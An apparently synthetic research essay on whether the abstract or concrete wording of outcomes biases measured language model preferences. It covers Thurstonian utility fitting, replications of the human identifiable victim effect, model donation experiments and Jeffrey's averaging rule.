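# Abstract and Concrete Descriptions of Outcomes in Measurements of Language Model Preferences

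## How outcomes are worded when a model's preferences are measured

To measure a language model's preferences, researchers show it short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the gift of a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and record which one it picks when it has to choose. From many such choices, they calculate each description's utility, a number that is higher the more reliably the model picks that description over others.

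Researchers in AI safety want to measure models' preferences because the risk from a system depends on what it tends to aim for as well as on what it can do. Other researchers study whether AI systems might have interests that deserve protection, and companies have started to make promises about this. Hung (2026) notes in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed in November 2025 to questioning every model before retiring it and publishing the answers.

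All such measurements depend on how the outcomes are worded. The abstract description "A person is harmed" and the concrete description "Maria breaks her leg" can refer to the same event, but the first is true of a vast number of events and the second of very few. If a model rates the two differently, the difference could come from the model's values, the extra information in the concrete description, or the way the question is asked.

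### From choices to utilities

Several later studies have reused the procedure that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues set out in *Utility Engineering*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They use "outcome" to mean a short text about an event or a state of the world. Their prompt introduces two outcomes as observations about the world. Next comes the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", followed by the outcomes, labeled Option A and Option B. The model has to answer with one letter. This is a forced choice because the prompt includes no option to decline or to call the outcomes equal.

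Suppose the two outcomes are "You receive a kayak" and "You receive a horse". The researchers ask the model to choose between them twenty times, ten with the kayak as Option A and ten with the horse as Option A. Swapping the order guards against bias towards one letter, since a model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome ten times, which counts as a tie. If the model chooses the horse 17 times out of 20, the observed probability of choosing it is 0.85.

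Mazeika and colleagues queried 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, about 7%. Their program starts with random pairs, makes a first estimate of the utilities, and then concentrates on pairs whose estimated utilities are close and on outcomes with few comparisons so far.

The next step turns the observed probabilities into utilities with a Thurstonian model. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the method to educational values, traces it to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927. The idea is that an outcome has no single fixed value. Each time a comparison comes up, the value of each outcome is a fresh draw from a bell curve, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability that x wins over y is then:

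P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here x and y are the two outcomes, and P is the probability that the model chooses x. The centres of the two bell curves, μ(x) and μ(y), are the fitted utilities that researchers report. The variances σ²(x) and σ²(y) measure how widely the draws scatter around each centre, and the square root of their sum is the spread of the difference between two draws. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, and Φ(0) is 0.5.

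If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84 times in 100. If both variances rise to 2, the fraction drops to 0.5 and the model should choose x only about 69 times in 100. A program fits the means and variances (1,000 numbers for 500 outcomes) by adjusting them until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

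The formula uses only the difference between two outcomes' mean utilities, so adding 10 to every utility would not change its predictions. A fitted utility therefore shows only where an outcome stands relative to the others in the set. The level of detail in the descriptions across that set can affect both the utility and any exchange rate between goods that researchers derive from it.

Mazeika and colleagues checked the fit on pairs of outcomes they had held back. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of preferences, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that chose at random. The choices are clearly not noise, but a good fit does not rule out an effect of wording. A language model that always favoured the more vividly written of two outcomes would also produce a consistent ranking, which the Thurstonian model would fit very well.

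Later studies have kept the core of the procedure but changed parts of it, and some of the changes matter for abstract outcomes. A careful respondent asked to choose between "A person is harmed" and "You lose $500" might say that it depends on the harm. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares forced choice with a format that allows the answers "Depends" and "Equal Preference". Under forced choice, such doubt can appear only as a split vote, which looks the same as indifference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts a reply with no clear choice as half a vote for each side, so doubt looks like indifference there too. The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues can give an ambiguous outcome a larger variance. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version that fixes every item's variance at 1, so any effect of ambiguity must go into the means or the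 error.

### How much the outcomes differ in detail

Mazeika and colleagues print twenty of their 500 outcomes in an appendix. These range from three words ("You receive $10") to fourteen (an hour of work on an essay about a book by David Hume). The amount of detail has little to do with the size of the event. The outcome about a cloud storage account with 10 terabytes of space is eleven words long, while the one about an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth is seven. "You receive a kayak" doesn't specify the kind of kayak, its condition or whether the recipient lives near water. "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" gives an exact figure but doesn't describe any of the huge number of lives that would change.

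Hume is the only person named in the twenty examples, and he appears only because of his book. Other outcomes mention a "famous athlete" who sets a record and an unnamed author who gets help with a novel, but none gives a person's age or history. A separate experiment in the same study compared named and unnamed people, using outcomes that gave years of healthy life to individuals such as Malala Yousafzai and Joe Biden, or to "a middle-class American". That comparison cannot isolate the effect of a name, because a model has learned much about Malala Yousafzai that would affect its choice.

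None of the twenty outcomes is repeated with more or less detail, so readers cannot tell from these examples how much of a fitted utility is due to the event and how much to its wording.

Mazeika and colleagues list a related problem among their limitations. An outcome describes the world relative to some starting point, but the question does not state that starting point, so each model can assume a different one. They give the example of a model that assumes a cure for cancer already exists and therefore assigns a fairly low utility to the outcome "cancer has been cured". They report little distortion from this in practice. Still, a model has to fill in more when an outcome is described in less detail, and a very general outcome is close to what the study calls an implicit lottery, an uncertain event whose probabilities the model must infer.

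### One outcome at five levels

The differences are easier to see when the event stays the same. The table describes one accident at five levels of detail.

| Level | Outcome | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person is harmed. | 4 |
| 2 | A person breaks a leg. | 5 |
| 3 | A 34-year-old woman breaks her leg in a fall at home. | 11 |
| 4 | Maria Delgado, a 34-year-old woman, breaks her leg in a fall at home. | 13 |
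| 5 | Maria Delgado, a 34-year-old woman, is carrying her daughter's birthday cake downstairs at home when she falls and breaks her leg. She lies on the cold tiles for an hour, calling out, until a neighbour hears her. | 37 |

Each level in the table entails all the levels above it, so if level 5 is true, levels 1 to 4 are also true. A specific outcome that entails a general one is a refinement of it. From the top of the table to the bottom, the descriptions become more specific, longer, more personal and more vivid. These properties usually change together, but they can be varied separately.

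A description is more specific when fewer possible events fit it. Level 2 adds only one word to level 1, but it rules out nearly everything that "harmed" could cover, from a bruise to a murder. It also changes how bad the event is likely to be. A model could reasonably regard the broken leg as the milder outcome if it interpreted "harmed" as a serious injury, or as the worse one if it interpreted "harmed" as a scratch.

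A description can get longer without becoming more specific. "It is the case that a person, that is to say some human being, is harmed in some way" has nineteen words, but it describes exactly the same events as the four words of level 1. If a model favours or avoids level 5, the experimenter needs a control of this kind, because the model may be reacting to the length of one of the two options.

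Identification means that the text singles out a particular person. Level 4 differs from level 3 only in the name, so this step comes closest in the table to changing only one thing, although a name such as Maria Delgado also hints at a language and a family background. A text can identify someone while barely describing them, as in "Person number 17 on the list breaks a leg." Level 3 gives an age, a sex and a place but doesn't identify anyone, because millions of women would fit the description.

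Vividness is how strongly a text evokes images and feeling. It can change while the facts stay nearly the same, as between "she sustains a fracture of the leg in a fall at home" and "she crashes to the floor at home and her leg snaps". Level 5 is vivid partly because of its phrasing and partly because it adds facts that make the accident worse, especially the hour on the tiles. An experimenter would naturally compare level 1 with level 5, but that comparison is the hardest to interpret because all of these properties and the severity of the event change at once.

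### What the robustness checks varied

Mazeika and colleagues did test whether their utilities depend on superficial features of the question. They varied five of them:

- the language, with translations of the questions and outcomes into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish;
- the syntax, through changes to capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and through typing errors;
- the framing of the question, for example "Which option do you prefer?" against "Which of these choices would you select?";
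- the labels of the options, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2 in place of A and B;
- the surrounding context, with the question placed inside long logs of software engineering work.

They refitted the utilities for each variation and correlated them with the utilities from the other versions, using random utilities as a baseline. The correlations they show, for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were all high.

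None of the five variations changes how much detail an outcome specifies. The researchers describe them as non-semantic and took care to preserve meaning in the translations. A refinement adds meaning by definition, so these checks don't test the effect of added detail.

The same method would also have trouble detecting such an effect. A shift that applies equally to every outcome changes neither a correlation nor a forced choice between two members of the same set. If somebody rewrote all 500 outcomes as short stories and every one became more attractive by the same amount, the model's choices among them would stay the same. To find the effect, an experimenter has to ask the model to choose between abstract and concrete versions, or compare both with the same unchanged outcomes. Even then, no simple rule determines how far apart "A person is harmed" and "Maria breaks her leg" should be,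 whereas *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* can check its utilities against the obvious rule that saving more people from one country should rank above saving fewer.

Later work has mostly varied other parts of the measurement. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the deployment context, the setting in which the model works. According to Hung, the exchange rates they derived changed by a median factor of 2.47.

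Hung kept the outcomes fixed and changed the type of question. He put 15 outcomes about a model's own situation, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, to eight models in five formats. One format was a forced choice in the exact words of Mazeika and colleagues. Others tested how large a penalty it took to make a model stop collecting points, or asked directly for an exchange rate. Of the variance between models, 87.6% was specific to the combination of model, format and outcome, and only 12.4% would persist across formats. In simulated data where format had no effect, the first share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases. The project came out of a short research sprint and dropped three of the eight models because they gave too few usable answers, so the exact percentages may not hold up. They still suggest that stability under new labels and translations is a poor predictor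 of stability under larger changes.

Hung also mentions a 2024 result that is more relevant to wording. Keeling and colleagues described the same intensity once in numbers and once in words, and models responded differently to the two descriptions. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) is closer still, because it tests language models for the identifiable victim effect, the human tendency to give more help to one particular person than to people who appear only as a number or a group. But the two cases differ in more than identification, since one person is fewer than a group and a victim's story adds length and vividness. An experiment that reworded the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* at each level of a ladder like the one above, changing one property at a time, would fill the gap directly. None of these studies does this, although others may, since the literature is growing quickly.

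If a model values an outcome differently when its description is made more concrete, the difference has at least three possible explanations. The model may have learned a human bias from its training text, and so give extra weight to identified people and vivid stories, as many human readers do. It may be responding rationally to new information, because the concrete text describes a narrower set of events that may really be better or worse. The difference may also be an artifact of the measurement, in which case it would shrink or disappear with a different question format, a different set of outcomes or texts of equal length.

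## The view that models have inherited a human bias

If language models have picked up a human bias that favours concrete descriptions, the identifiable victim effect is the obvious candidate. This explanation is simple and plausible, but the effect in people is smaller and more disputed than one would expect from its fame.

### Rokia and the statistics

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling noted that societies spend far more on rescuing known individuals in danger than on preventing deaths among people nobody can name in advance, whom he called "statistical lives". In 1987, for example, the public sent over $700,000 after a toddler known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas.

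Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested the idea with real money. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter about donating some or all of it to the charity Save the Children. Some letters contained only statistics, for example that food shortages were affecting three million children in Malawi. Others had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. On average, people gave $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics. In a later study in the same series, the averages were $2.38 and $1.14.

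Psychologists usually express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The first gap has a d of roughly 0.9, which is large.

Small and colleagues call this a bias because people value lives inconsistently. They don't claim that people give too much to Rokia or too little to the millions, since there is no correct amount to give. The researchers also told some participants about the effect before asking for money. Giving to Rokia then fell to $1.36, while giving in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26. Their explanation is that a specific, vivid person arouses sympathy quickly, and that careful thought can reduce this sympathy but doesn't create it for people described only by statistics.

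The letter about Rokia singles out one child, but it also includes a photograph and promises that the money will help to feed and educate her. People also respond to the proportion of a group affected, not just the number. Ten deaths in a village of 200 cause more concern than ten deaths in a country of many millions, and Rokia is the only member of her group.

*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) removed most of these differences. In one experiment, participants who had kept their money could share it with others who had lost theirs and were identified only by number. They gave more if a draw had already settled which number would receive the money than if the draw was still to come. In a second experiment, people gave more towards a house for a needy family when told by letter that the family "has been selected" than when told that it "will be selected".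 The donors learned nothing about the family in either case, so more information can't explain this result. It is therefore the best evidence that identification alone affects people.

Kogut and Ritov found a limit to the effect in another well-known study, *The "identified victim" effect*. They asked people to help either one sick child or a group of eight, with or without identifying details such as a picture. The details raised contributions considerably for the single child, but not for the group.

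### How well the human effect has held up

Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results from this literature in 2016 and found an average correlation of r = 0.05 (d of about 0.10) between identifying victims and receiving help. For a single identified victim, the correlation was 0.10 (d of about 0.20). For identified groups, it was slightly negative and not clearly different from zero.

Even these figures may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same data with a correction for this and found r = 0.002, which is practically zero. They also repeated the study by Small and colleagues with hypothetical donations, after preregistering their hypotheses and analysis, and found no effect. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this attempt as failed in its entry on the original study, *Sympathy and callousness*, and records no other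 attempt.

Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated Kogut and Ritov's comparison between an identified and an unidentified single child. The original comparison had fewer than thirty people in each group and found a d of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.16). The replication had over 200 in each group. On average, people offered $2.75 of a hypothetical $5 to the identified child and $2.85 to the unidentified one, a d of −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.13), which makes an effect of the original size unlikely.

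Defenders of the effect can fairly object that the replication of Small and colleagues used hypothetical money, since the original participants gave up real cash. This objection doesn't apply to Majumder and colleagues, because the study they repeated was also hypothetical. A better objection to their replication is that it reused the original photographs, which were distorted, against Kogut and Ritov's advice. The unclear pictures may have weakened the identification.

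Other results also conflict. In an experiment, Galmarini found that human donors gave more on average to unidentified recipients than to identified ones. In contrast, *Helping one or helping many* pools 95 samples with 13,259 people and concludes that larger groups of victims attract less help. But that result concerns the number of victims, and a person can care less about large groups without caring more about identified victims.

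Models could have inherited the effect even if it is weak in humans. They learn from what people write, and people write a great deal about single victims. Charities put one child on the poster because they believe it works, and newspapers covered Baby Jessica far more than the thousands of children who die in accidents each year. Raiyan makes this argument too, noting that training text is full of humanitarian stories and persuasive appeals. A model could therefore learn a stronger version of the effect than real donors show. In that case, it would have inherited a style of writing, or a common belief about donors, more than a bias in how people decide.

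### Other human biases in models

There is good evidence that models reproduce some human biases. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) converted classic psychology experiments into text and gave them to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3 showed several effects found in people, including priming, in which an earlier stimulus influences a later response, but it did not show anchoring, the pull of an initial number on later estimates. The paper leaves open whether the model imitated the effects or whether they arose anew from the way it processes language.

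*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) is more relevant here because it concerns victims. It tests for the "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to rate people as more moral when someone has wronged them. On a nine-point scale, being a victim raised ratings by 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, which was close to the human result, and by 1.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But none of the models reproduced the human tendency to think less of victims who had earlier consented to something related.

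Models therefore inherit some human biases but not others. A model can show one bias about victims more strongly than people do and lack another entirely, so only a direct test can establish whether it has the identifiable victim effect.

### Sixteen models with five dollars each

Raiyan ran that test in March and April 2026 on sixteen models from nine developers. The ten experiments produced 51,955 usable answers. Most of the experiments follow Small and colleagues closely. The prompt tells the model that it has earned five dollars for a survey and can give some of it to Save the Children. It then gives either the statistics on hunger or a short text about Rokia or another named child. The model picks a whole number of dollars from zero to five, though no money is actually donated, and rates its feelings about the situation.

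Raiyan used paraphrases of the texts (three, according to the description of the method) in case a result depended on a particular wording. He also ran each prompt at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At 0 the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, and at 0.7 its answers can vary. He ran each condition three times at 0 and ten times at 0.7.

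Experiment 1 compares responses to a named child with responses to statistics. It also varies the model's role (no role, a participant in a study, or an adviser) and whether the model is asked about its own donation, what a typical person should give, or what it would advise. Across all models, the average was $4.06 for the named child and $3.79 for the statistics. Raiyan reports the difference as a pooled d of 0.223.

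The models differed widely. The table shows nine of the sixteen, with their average donations and the value of d for both temperatures combined and for each separately. A negative d means the model gave more in response to the statistics.

| Model | Named child | Statistics | d overall | d at 0 | d at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | no value |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
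| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 70B base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | no value | 0.41 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Of the sixteen models, nine gave more to the named child, five gave more in response to the statistics, and two gave the full five dollars every time. If each model counts as one observation, the average d is 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero (about −0.04 to 0.79). The evidence is therefore strong that some models favour the named child, but weaker that models in general do.

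The results for individual models are also less stable than they appear in the overall column. GPT-5.2 has the most negative value in the study, but at temperature 0 it favoured the named child. GPT-OSS-120B switches in the opposite direction. Kimi K2.5 has the highest overall value, but that value is based on only 35 usable answers. Raiyan concludes that models specialised in reasoning reverse the effect, but DeepSeek R1, the clearest example of such a model, shows no effect at temperature 0.

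### Checking the pooled figure

The pooled d of 0.223 also conflicts with figures in an appendix. Raiyan reports 3,726 trials for Experiment 1, and the appendix splits the same trials by temperature but gives lower averages. Combined, those averages come to about $3.55 for the named child and $3.38 for the statistics, which reduces the gap from 27 cents to 17 and d to about 0.13.

The likely reason is that the headline figures use only about half of the trials. The sample sizes listed for the individual models add up to 1,823, and Raiyan's p-value for the pooled effect (two in a million) is what a d of 0.223 would produce with about 1,800 trials. With 3,726 trials, it would be far smaller. Raiyan doesn't mention the discrepancy, so it is unclear which trials are missing from the headline figures and why.

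The number of independent answers may be much lower still. For thirteen of the models, the average donation at each temperature is an exact multiple of 20 cents. Five fixed whole-dollar answers, each repeated ten times, would always produce such averages, while fifty answers that varied freely would rarely do so every time. The reported effect sizes also fit this pattern. At the higher temperature, those for Llama 3 70B Instruct are what would result if the model always gave $5 to the named child and, in all ten runs, answered the five versions of the statistical question with $3, $3, $5, $5 and $5.

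If this is right, the repeated runs add almost no information, and a p-value that counts every run as a separate observation makes the result look far more certain than it is. This is like asking one person the same question ten times and counting the answers as if they came from ten people. Raiyan has published the data, so other researchers can check this.

### Larger than in people, or the same?

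Raiyan's comparisons of the pooled effect with the human one are inconsistent. Raiyan puts the pooled effect at about twice the human figure in the results section, but describes it as close to the human figure in the discussion and calls the two comparable in the conclusion.

The first claim depends on a mix-up between two measures of effect size. Raiyan gives Lee and Feeley's result for a single identified victim as d = 0.10, but 0.10 is their correlation for such victims, which corresponds to a d of about 0.20. Their average over all studies, including those with groups, is a d of 0.10. The 0.223 is therefore almost the same as the human effect for a single identified victim, and the 0.13 from the full set of trials is somewhat smaller.

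The human baseline of 0.20 is also unreliable, because correcting for publication bias brings it close to zero. Almost any effect in models would be many times larger than the corrected figure. We can conclude only that the average effect in these models is small and about as large as the one in the published human studies.

The average is also of little use for predicting how a particular model behaves. Someone who uses a model to rank grant applications needs to know how that model behaves, and the models in Experiment 1 ranged from strongly preferring the named child to strongly preferring the statistics. The developers of the leading models Raiyan tested have since released successors, and as of October 2026 there appears to be no replication on newer models.

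### Three warnings before the question

Experiment 3 offers better support for the inherited-bias view. Before asking for a donation, Raiyan gave the models one of three short texts about the effect. The first explained that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. The second reworded this to say that people react less strongly to statistics. The third called the preference for identified victims irrational and told the model to be consistent and to give where the money would do the most good.

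The preference persisted after all three texts, with d values of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.27 respectively, and the differences were well within what chance would produce. It also held at both temperatures, with a gap of about 33 cents. A preference that persists after an explicit instruction to drop it looks more like a bias than a considered judgment. Still, the text about Rokia includes promises of food, schooling and medical care, while the statistics include nothing about what a donation would achieve. A model could therefore follow the instruction faithfully and still favor Rokia on the grounds that the money would do more good for her.

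People behaved differently in the same situation. Small and colleagues had used the first two texts with 99 participants, who afterwards gave similar amounts whichever letter they read. If models had simply inherited the human effect, one would expect it to fade under the same conditions, but the models kept their preference after the warning.

### Emily, Katya and Rokia

Experiment 10 tests whether models favor victims who are culturally close to a Western reader. The named child is Emily from rural Appalachia in the United States, Katya from Moldova or Rokia from Mali. Each is seven years old, is described in a short life story and needs medical treatment that her family cannot afford. The alternative is a set of statistics about poor or sick children in the same region.

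Here the preference for the named child is very large, with d = 1.26 for the United States, 1.14 for Moldova and 0.99 for Mali. Distance matters far less. Models gave $4.08 to the American child and $3.80 to the Malian one, a difference of 28 cents, while the amounts for the statistics stayed between $2.80 and $2.88. GPT-OSS-20B gave $4.53 to the nearest child and $2.76 to the most distant, which would account for about 11 of the 28 cents if all sixteen models counted equally.

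Models could easily inherit a preference for nearby victims, since most training text is in English and much of it comes from Western countries. Majumder and colleagues found a similar preference in Americans, who offered less to identified children with Russian names and nationality than to identified American children. Galmarini, however, found no difference between average donations to members of the donor's own group and to outsiders. In Raiyan's texts, the more distant children are also slightly worse off, as Emily weighs 35 pounds, Katya 30 and Rokia 28. A model that responded only to need should have favoured Rokia, so the bias towards the nearer child may be a little stronger than it looks.

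More importantly, the basic effect quadrupled between two experiments. The same models, with the same five dollars to give, gave the named child 27 cents more in Experiment 1 and about $1.08 more in Experiment 10. A stable inherited bias shouldn't change that much between experiments on the same subject, so differences in the texts must explain much of the increase.

In Experiment 1, the description of Rokia is brief and both texts are about hunger. In Experiment 10, the named child has braids or freckles and a favourite pastime, and her life is in danger. The statistical versions describe thousands of children who are poor or lack healthcare, without stating that any of them will die. The prompt also asks for a donation towards "the medical treatment described below", but the statistical versions don't describe any treatment, so a model may donate less simply because the purpose of the money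 is unclear.

Raiyan's Experiment 8, which also concerns medical treatment, gives an idea of how much this matters. A single child's life is in danger whether or not the text identifies the child, and a full description raises donations by only d = 0.25. Even nearly identical questions gave different results. In the ordinary conditions of Experiments 2, 4 and 6, before any lesson, comparison or instruction to reason, the named child received 36, 16 and 17 cents more.

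### Does training make the bias stronger?

Developers usually build a chatbot in two main stages. They first train a base model to predict text in a very large collection of documents. They then train it further to follow requests, which makes it an instruct model. This second stage often uses people's ratings to teach the model to give answers they like. Raiyan argues that it amplifies the identifiable victim effect, because raters reward answers that sound warm and sympathetic.

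The best evidence comes from two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. The instruct version has a d of 1.38, about three times the base version's 0.47, mostly because its answers vary less. The gaps in dollars are similar. The instruct model gave 99 cents more to the named child than in response to the statistics, and the base model gave 86 cents more. Since d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, these figures imply a standard deviation of about $0.72 for the instruct model and $1.83 for the base model.

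The smaller pair in the same family adds little evidence. The instruct version of Llama 3 8B gave five dollars every time, so its answers couldn't reveal a preference. The base version often failed to answer in the required format, so it left few usable results. Overall it favoured the statistics, but at temperature 0 it favoured the named child.

Raiyan also compares GPT-OSS-120B, which has a d of 1.55, with GPT-OSS-20B, which has −0.19. Both are instruct models and they differ in size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the second stage. The order also reverses at temperature 0, where the larger model has the lower d. Raiyan acknowledges that base and instruct versions can differ in more than their exposure to human feedback and calls the evidence suggestive, though there seems to be too little of it to justify even that description.

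The comparison between the 70B models also supports the inherited-bias view. If the base model already favours the named child by 86 cents, much of the preference probably comes from the original training text, as it should if the bias is inherited. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single base model with fewer than a hundred usable answers at the higher temperature.

### Answering as a person would

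A model can give human-like answers without having a human bias, because it can imitate people on request. In Experiments 2 to 10, Raiyan told every model that it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that predicted what a typical donor would do and answered accordingly would have followed the instruction. Its answer would show how it expects donors to behave, which might differ from its own preferences.

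The choice of texts makes this more likely. The story of Rokia and the figures for Malawi come directly from *Sympathy and callousness*, a widely discussed paper. The models' training data may well have included descriptions of the experiment and its result. When Raiyan asked the models about the identifiable victim effect, nearly all could describe it. A prompt with the same charity, the same child and the same five dollars could lead a model to recall the published finding.

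In some respects the models don't behave like people. In Experiment 8, identifying details increased donations to groups as well as to single children, contrary to Kogut and Ritov's findings. The link between feelings and giving also differs. Among Small and colleagues' participants who had received no lesson, reported feelings and donations correlated at 0.55 for Rokia and 0.39 for the statistics. In Raiyan's Experiment 1, the correlation was lower for the named child (0.35) than for the statistics (0.59). Raiyan suggests that this may be partly because so many models gave the maximum to the named child, which left less variation in their donations.

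Experiment 1 could help to separate bias from imitation, because the models had no role to play in a third of its conditions. If they favoured the named child just as much in those conditions, it would be hard to argue that they were only acting the part of a donor. Raiyan reports the results for all three roles together, so someone still has to make that comparison from the published data.

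## The view that a more detailed description is a different outcome

Calling a model biased because it gives more to Rokia than in response to statistics assumes that the two texts should get the same answer. Raiyan's texts differed in the help they promised and in the danger the children faced, so a model could treat them differently without making a mistake. The same reasoning applies to two descriptions of a single event. "Maria breaks her leg" describes a limited injury, while "A person is harmed" leaves open that the person dies, so anyone who cares how serious an injury is has a reason to value the two statements differently. Decision theory offers a way to calculate how large the difference should be.

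### Jeffrey's averaging rule

In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice, an outcome has to include everything that affects its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of "I drink lemonade this weekend", which is too vague to count as an outcome because lemonade is better in hot weather than in cold. The description has to specify the weather, and also who shares the lemonade if that matters. By this standard, hardly any of the texts that researchers show to models count as outcomes.

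Richard Jeffrey's theory, from 1965, has no such requirement. In it, people value propositions, which are statements that can be true or false, at any level of detail. The value of a general statement is the average of the values of the different ways it could be true, and each of these counts in proportion to its probability if the statement is true:

V(A) = P(a₁ | A) × V(a₁) + P(a₂ | A) × V(a₂) + … + P(aₙ | A) × V(aₙ)

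A is the general statement and V is its value. If A is true, exactly one of the refinements a₁ to aₙ is true. P(a₁ | A) is the probability of a₁ given that A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the refinements don't have to be fully specific. For example, the value of a broken leg is itself an average over the values of clean fractures and fractures that never heal properly.

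Suppose that "A person is harmed" refers to one accident with one victim, and that a model considers only three possible injuries.

| Injury | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Broken leg | 0.3 | −5 | −1.5 |
| Death | 0.1 | −50 | −5.0 |
| "A person is harmed" | 1.0 | | −7.1 |

A model with these values should rate Maria's broken leg, at −5, as less bad than the abstract harm, at −7.1. The abstract harm is worse because of the one-in-ten chance of death, which contributes 5 of the 7.1 points. Maria's name plays no part in the calculation, though someone who saw only the two ratings might think that the model gives less weight to a victim once she has a name.

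The order reverses if the model assigns a 1% chance to death and a 69% chance to a bruise. The abstract harm then comes to about −2.7, and Maria's broken leg is the worse of the two. The order switches when the chance of death is just under 6%. Two models with the same values could therefore rank the abstract and concrete descriptions differently, only because they assign different probabilities to what usually happens to people who are "harmed".

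### Telling an error from a guess

The averaging rule still excludes some answers. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so "A person is harmed" must fall between −1 and −50. If a model rated it −60, then learning how badly the person was harmed would be good news whatever the answer, which makes no sense. Jeffrey's theory includes this constraint as an axiom called Averaging, under which no statement can be strictly better or strictly worse than all the ways it could be true.

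This range test is easy to apply because it needs only a ranking, not fitted utilities. An experimenter can ask the model to choose between the general outcome and each refinement. The model breaks the rule if it prefers every refinement to the general outcome, or the general outcome to every refinement. A few inconsistent answers could be chance, so the pattern has to hold over many choices.

No researcher can list every refinement that "harmed" covers. If the list above leaves out paralysis, for example, a model that considers paralysis worse than death could rightly put the abstract harm below −50. A better general outcome states all its refinements in the text, such as "One of three climbers, Maria, Tom or Aisha, breaks a leg." If the model rates each version that names the injured climber as worse than the general one, no set of probabilities for the three climbers can justify its answers.

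A value inside the range is much harder to judge. In the worked example, a 12.4% chance of death and an 87.6% chance of a bruise would also give about −7.1, with no chance of a broken leg. To find out whether −7.1 is right for a given model, the experimenter needs to know the probability that model assigns to each harm.

When a general outcome has exactly two refinements, the fitted utilities imply a belief about how likely each one is. Suppose a model's utilities are 10 for a patient's recovery after an operation, −50 for the patient's death, and 4 for "A patient has an operation". Under the averaging rule, these utilities imply a 90% chance of recovery, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the model's stated probability of recovery is 99%, the general outcome should have a utility of 9.4. The 5.4-point gap could come from a bias against the general description, or from a stated probability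 that has little to do with the model's choices.

This calculation assumes that the distances between the fitted utilities behave like the values in Jeffrey's equation. They may not, because they come from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another. A ranking alone doesn't determine the probabilities either. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences which meet certain conditions fit Jeffrey's theory, but they generally fit it with more than one set of probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those sets can even differ on which of two events is more likely. The experimenter therefore has to get the probabilities in some other way, most obviously by asking the model for them.

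Whether a model's answers to such questions reflect anything like a belief is an open research problem. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that describing highly capable models as having beliefs is useful, and that an inferred belief generally predicts a model's output better in more capable models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a way to check stated probabilities against choices. Suppose a model assigns two groups of patients the same 30% chance of an illness but recommends treatment for only one group, and the patients in that group turn out to be ill more often. The model's choices then contain information about the illness that its stated probabilities lack. No rational decision-maker, whatever its values, could believe those probabilities and choose this way.

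The check requires data on real events, so it won't work for a vague statement such as "A person is harmed". It could work for "A patient who comes to an emergency department after a fall has a fracture", because hospitals keep records. Outcomes of this kind would be a good starting point for researchers who want to test the averaging rule on harms.

### Implicit lotteries

The nearest existing test is in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.), which first checks whether models value explicit gambles correctly. For example, the utility of "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and $0. The paper then runs the same check on implicit lotteries, where the text gives no probabilities. For example, it compares "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with victories by individual candidates. This is a test of Jeffrey's rule, though the paper does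 not name it, with the party's victory as the general outcome and the candidates' victories as its refinements.

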